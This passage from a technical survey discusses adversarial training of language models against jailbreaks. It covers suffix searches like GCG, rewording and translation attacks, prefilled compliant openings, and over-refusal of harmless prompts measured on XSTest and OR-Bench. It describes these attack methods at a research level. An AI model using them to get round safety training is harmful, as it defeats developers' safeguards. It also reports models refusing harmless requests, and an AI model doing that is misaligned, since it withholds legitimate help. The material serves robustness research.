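| Allowed set | Training requests rewritten by an attacker model | 24% |
| Prompts | New requests in other tenses and languages, with the strongest suffix search | 58% |

With the requests and the allowed set fixed, more steps and starting points raise the attack success rate (ASR) from 4% to 18%. The training attack therefore missed many suffixes that work and did not solve the inner problem. The last tenfold increase in steps adds only one percentage point, so this kind of search has probably found most of what it can.

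Rewriting the same requests gives 24%, compared with 19% for the best suffix search. With 200 requests, a five-point difference could easily be chance, so it is little evidence that suffixes were too narrow a set of attacks. The main problem is the 58% on new requests. A better search in training might remove most of the gap between 4% and 19%, but it would probably do little to lower the 58%.

The developer also sends 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model refuses 41% of them, up from 6% before training. The loss rewarded refusals but didn't penalise mistaken ones enough.

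As a control, the developer should run the same prompts on the original model, because the new requests may simply be harder to recognise as harmful. A rising ASR also doesn't prove that a stronger training attack would have produced a better model, since even the best weights may leave the worst-case loss high. To test this, the developer could retrain the model twice, once with a longer search on the old requests and once with the old search on more varied requests.

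### A longer search in the same set

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, defined an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "purple" rather than one that is harmful, so that no judge could misclassify it. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models to avoid the word, using questions that invite it. All three avoided it on ordinary questions, but suffixes found by GCG made them use it almost every time. Kim and colleagues then continued training with such suffixes added to half of the questions.

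The table shows how often the resulting models avoided the word:

| Model | Suffixes optimised on the earlier version | Suffixes optimised on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 7.7% |

The suffixes in the first test were new to the models, but they targeted weights that training had since changed. A developer who ran only that test would have reported a perfect defence.

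A new search with too small a budget could have been just as misleading, because training generally made the attack harder to optimise. When Kim and colleagues used more ordinary fine-tuning data, the search similarly made slower progress, but a longer search still broke the model completely. The ASR at a fixed budget can therefore fall even though successful attacks remain.

For two of the models, the attacker got a larger allowed set or a different prompt format as well as a different search. Vicuna gives the clearest comparison. The attack on its final version did not need longer suffixes or more steps than the attack on the earlier version, yet the defence failed every time. Vicuna was trained against a fixed collection of suffixes, so the attacks used in training never adapted as its weights changed.

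*Risk Under Pressure* plots the attack success rate against the computation the attacker has used, rather than reporting it at one budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, a larger budget would probably find more failures. The results also depend on the attack. Safety training with reinforcement learning lowered PAIR's success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75%, but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. A developer who used only one of these attacks would conclude that the training had made the model safer or less safe depending on which one they chose.

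Adding attack steps does not help when the gradient is zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined image classifiers that read voting ballots. Some gave one answer a probability of exactly 1, and numerical rounding then reduced the gradient to zero. Gradient attacks had no direction to follow, so the classifiers seemed robust until the attack used a different loss. A thorough search test should therefore vary the attack's loss as well, and include a method that does not use gradients. For attacks on embeddings, another check is the cosine between the one-step and multi-step directions, which fell during the collapse of image classifiers.

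A good pass mark combines several of these precautions. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) counts a model as defended once the ASR is at most 10% at two consecutive checkpoints. The test attack takes twice as many iterations as the longest one used in training. Accuracy without an attack must also stay within two points of its starting value, which rules out a defence that works by making the model useless.

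### More prompts or more attack steps

Hu and colleagues argue that models fail on simple rewordings and translations because the range of training prompts is too narrow. If they are right, much of the effort spent on stronger inner attacks addresses the wrong error. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts by working backwards from harmful answers.

Hu and colleagues generated prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. They gave it a harmful answer and had it fill in a prompt that could have led to that answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were about to train. They then trained the model on these 1,600 prompts with the embedding attack from continuous adversarial training (CAT).

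The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 other requests. Best-of-N tries many randomly scrambled versions of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from the diffusion model.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
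| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training against the embedding attack and training on generated prompts repair different weaknesses. CAT stops Best-of-N but barely affects inpainting, while training on generated prompts alone does the reverse. After either kind of training alone, at least one attack still succeeds on 88% of requests, compared with 36% after both together. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share was 93% for CAT and 18% for DAT.

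This is good evidence that a stronger search around the same prompts has limited value. Hu and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps and the strength of the term that preserves ordinary behaviour, but CAT and MixAT did not match DAT's resistance to inpainting at similar levels of helpfulness. Dropping the inner attack would still be a mistake, because the model trained only on generated prompts remained highly vulnerable to Best-of-N.

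The size of DAT's advantage depends heavily on the inpainting test, which generates its prompts in the same way as DAT's training data. Together, the other four attacks (the three in the table and repeated sampling of the plain request) succeeded on at most 17% of requests to the CAT-trained Llama and at most 18% to the DAT-trained one, based on the sum of their separate rates. DAT still does better on Qwen, where these attacks succeeded on at least 14% of requests to the CAT-trained model and at most 8% to the DAT-trained one. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests motivate their argument.

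Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 lowered the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%. But when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts out of 1,000, instead of the 16 most effective, the rate was 61%, higher than with a single effective prompt. Choosing the most effective prompts is a search for strong attacks, done once before training over a wide range of natural wordings. The result therefore supports searching more widely as much as collecting more data.

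Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones:

$$\lvert R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{generated}}\rvert \le 2M\varepsilon$$

Here the two R terms are the average worst-case losses on real and generated prompts, and M bounds the size of the loss. The distance ε between the two distributions of prompts for a given harmful answer is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 1. The paper does not measure ε. If it is close to 1, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because two losses between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M.

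Kim and colleagues tested translation by asking their questions in French and checking for "violet", the French word for purple. Before adversarial training, the three models avoided the word on 98–100% of the questions. Training on suffixes lowered that share to 68.1% for Llama, 73.3% for Llama 2 Chat and 24.6% for Vicuna, which is close to the 23.9% for Vicuna with no defence. Some of the fall may come from how they picked the models, because they chose the earlier versions partly for their results in French but did not do so for the adversarially trained ones.

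It is sometimes unclear whether a failure comes from a narrow allowed set or from too few training prompts. For example, a past-tense request can count as an attack on the original request or as a new prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that natural prompts that lead to harmful answers tend to work on many models, whereas optimised attacks tend to work mainly on the model they target. Trying the successful prompts on several unrelated models would show which kind they are. If most transfer, as R2D2's weakness to polite wording might, it makes sense to train on more varied prompts. The distinction isn't sharp, because in *Risk Under Pressure* suffixes optimised on one model still worked on 15% of requests to another.

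### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero under every attack. Searching harder, widening the allowed set and adding harmful prompts don't change this, because every refusal counts as a failed attack. The only way to detect this failure is to test the model on prompts it should answer.

XSTest, a standard test for this, has 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. Liu and colleagues used it to compare their self-play method with latent adversarial training (LAT). The last column gives the attack success rate (ASR) on jailbreaks from HarmBench.

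| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Unsafe XSTest prompts handled safely | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4% | 92.0% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LAT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with self-play | 94.8% | 95.5% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.8% | 89.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LAT | 55.2% | 100% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with self-play | 96.4% | 92.0% | 16.5% |

LAT did far better than the other methods on ASR, but it left Llama answering only one of the 250 harmless prompts, so on this test the model no longer separated harmless requests from unsafe ones. The Qwen model had almost the same ASR as Llama but still answered more than half of the harmless prompts, a difference that ASR doesn't measure.

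The 0.4% figure may not be typical of LAT, which is difficult to tune. Hu and colleagues found a much smaller loss when they tested a released LAT model based on Llama 3 8B, which scored 0.444 on XSTest, compared with 0.660 for the original. The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, because their results for the original models differ widely. The released model also failed on 94% of requests under inpainting, so refusing more harmless prompts had not made it robust.

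The Llama model that failed XSTest still answered 82.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which are written to look like jailbreaks. A version of Liu and colleagues' own method, in which the model does not reason before it answers, had the opposite problem. That model answered 98.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts but only 52.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Using only one of the two tests would have missed a serious fault in one of these models.

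Tests on ordinary requests can miss over-refusal. In *CHASE*, the trained defender refused none of 100 everyday instructions but many XSTest prompts that involved fiction or role-play. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences that refused fewer than 1% of questions in science, mathematics and programming tests but raised the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points.

Refusal counts also depend on how refusals are detected. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a language model to classify answers, because a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" would miss a polite explanation that ends by changing the subject. The paper reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal turned down 9.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, so its refusals were largely selective.

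### Correcting over-refusal after training

One response to over-refusal is to leave the adversarial training unchanged and adjust the model's hidden states when it answers. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LATPC. Its training resembles ReFAT's, but it removes the refusal direction only in the coordinates where harmful and harmless requests differ most consistently.

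The correction uses a simple classifier at each layer, trained to separate clearly harmless prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. If w and b are the classifier's weights and offset, it gives a hidden state h the probability p = sigmoid(w·h + b) of belonging to the second group. When p exceeds a threshold p₀ close to zero, the method moves h by the smallest amount that brings p down to the threshold:

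$$h' = h + \frac{\operatorname{logit}(p_0) - (w\cdot h + b)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For example, if w·h + b = 3 and w has length 2, then p is about 0.95. With p₀ = 0.01, the hidden state moves about 3.8 units towards the harmless side.

Yi and colleagues measured refusals on 130 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. They also measured the ASR under an adaptive attack, with and without the correction.

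| Model | Refused before training | Refused after training | Refused with correction | ASR without correction | ASR with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.0% | 52.3% | 36.2% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.5% | 83.1% | 45.0% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.1% | 48.5% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |

The correction undoes 38% to 63% of the over-refusal that training added. (For Llama, the paper's main results give 26.2% instead of 36.2%, but only 36.2% fits its reported 16.1-point reduction.) The benefit may be smaller on other kinds of prompt, because the classifier's training examples and the test prompts both came from OR-Bench.

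On Mistral, the correction also more than doubled the attack's success rate. The classifier never learned what a truly harmful request looks like, so the correction may also move some harmful requests to the harmless side. The large drop in Llama's attack success rate is harder to explain, since moving a request towards the harmless side should not make the model more likely to refuse it. The shift may disrupt an attack that was optimised without it. Optimising the attack again with the correction in place would test this.

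### What a failed attack leaves open

Any attack within the allowed set gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness, but if an attack fails, a better one may still exist. In the invented example, the ASR levelled off at 19%, but all the searches used the same method and could have missed the same suffixes.

Testing more requests does not remove this uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 200 requests, the usual 95% confidence limit on its true success rate is about 1.5%, but that limit applies only to the same attack on similar requests. If the attack failed on all 20,000 requests in a larger test, the limit would be a hundred times lower but still would not apply to a stronger attack.

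Even the lower bound depends on a reliable judge. Kim and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier flagged 64.3% of a model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions as harmful. Similar mistakes on jailbreak tests could push the measured ASR above the true worst case.

The tests for new prompts and over-refusal have similar limits. A model that handles French and past-tense requests safely may still fail on Zulu ones, and a model that answers every harmless prompt in XSTest may refuse other harmless prompts. Tests on the final model alone also cannot reveal cycling. Detecting it requires testing saved attackers against saved defenders.

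A model can also pass all four tests and still comply when an attacker writes a compliant opening for its answer. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found this weakness in a DAT-trained Qwen model. They prove that if a model's behaviour after each opening can vary independently, two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. Real networks share weights between openings, so the proof doesn't predict what training will produce. A fifth test that starts from compliant openings is therefore useful.

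Only a proof can bound the worst-case loss from above. Wong and colleagues proved such bounds for small digit classifiers, but none of the refusal-training studies proves one for a language model.
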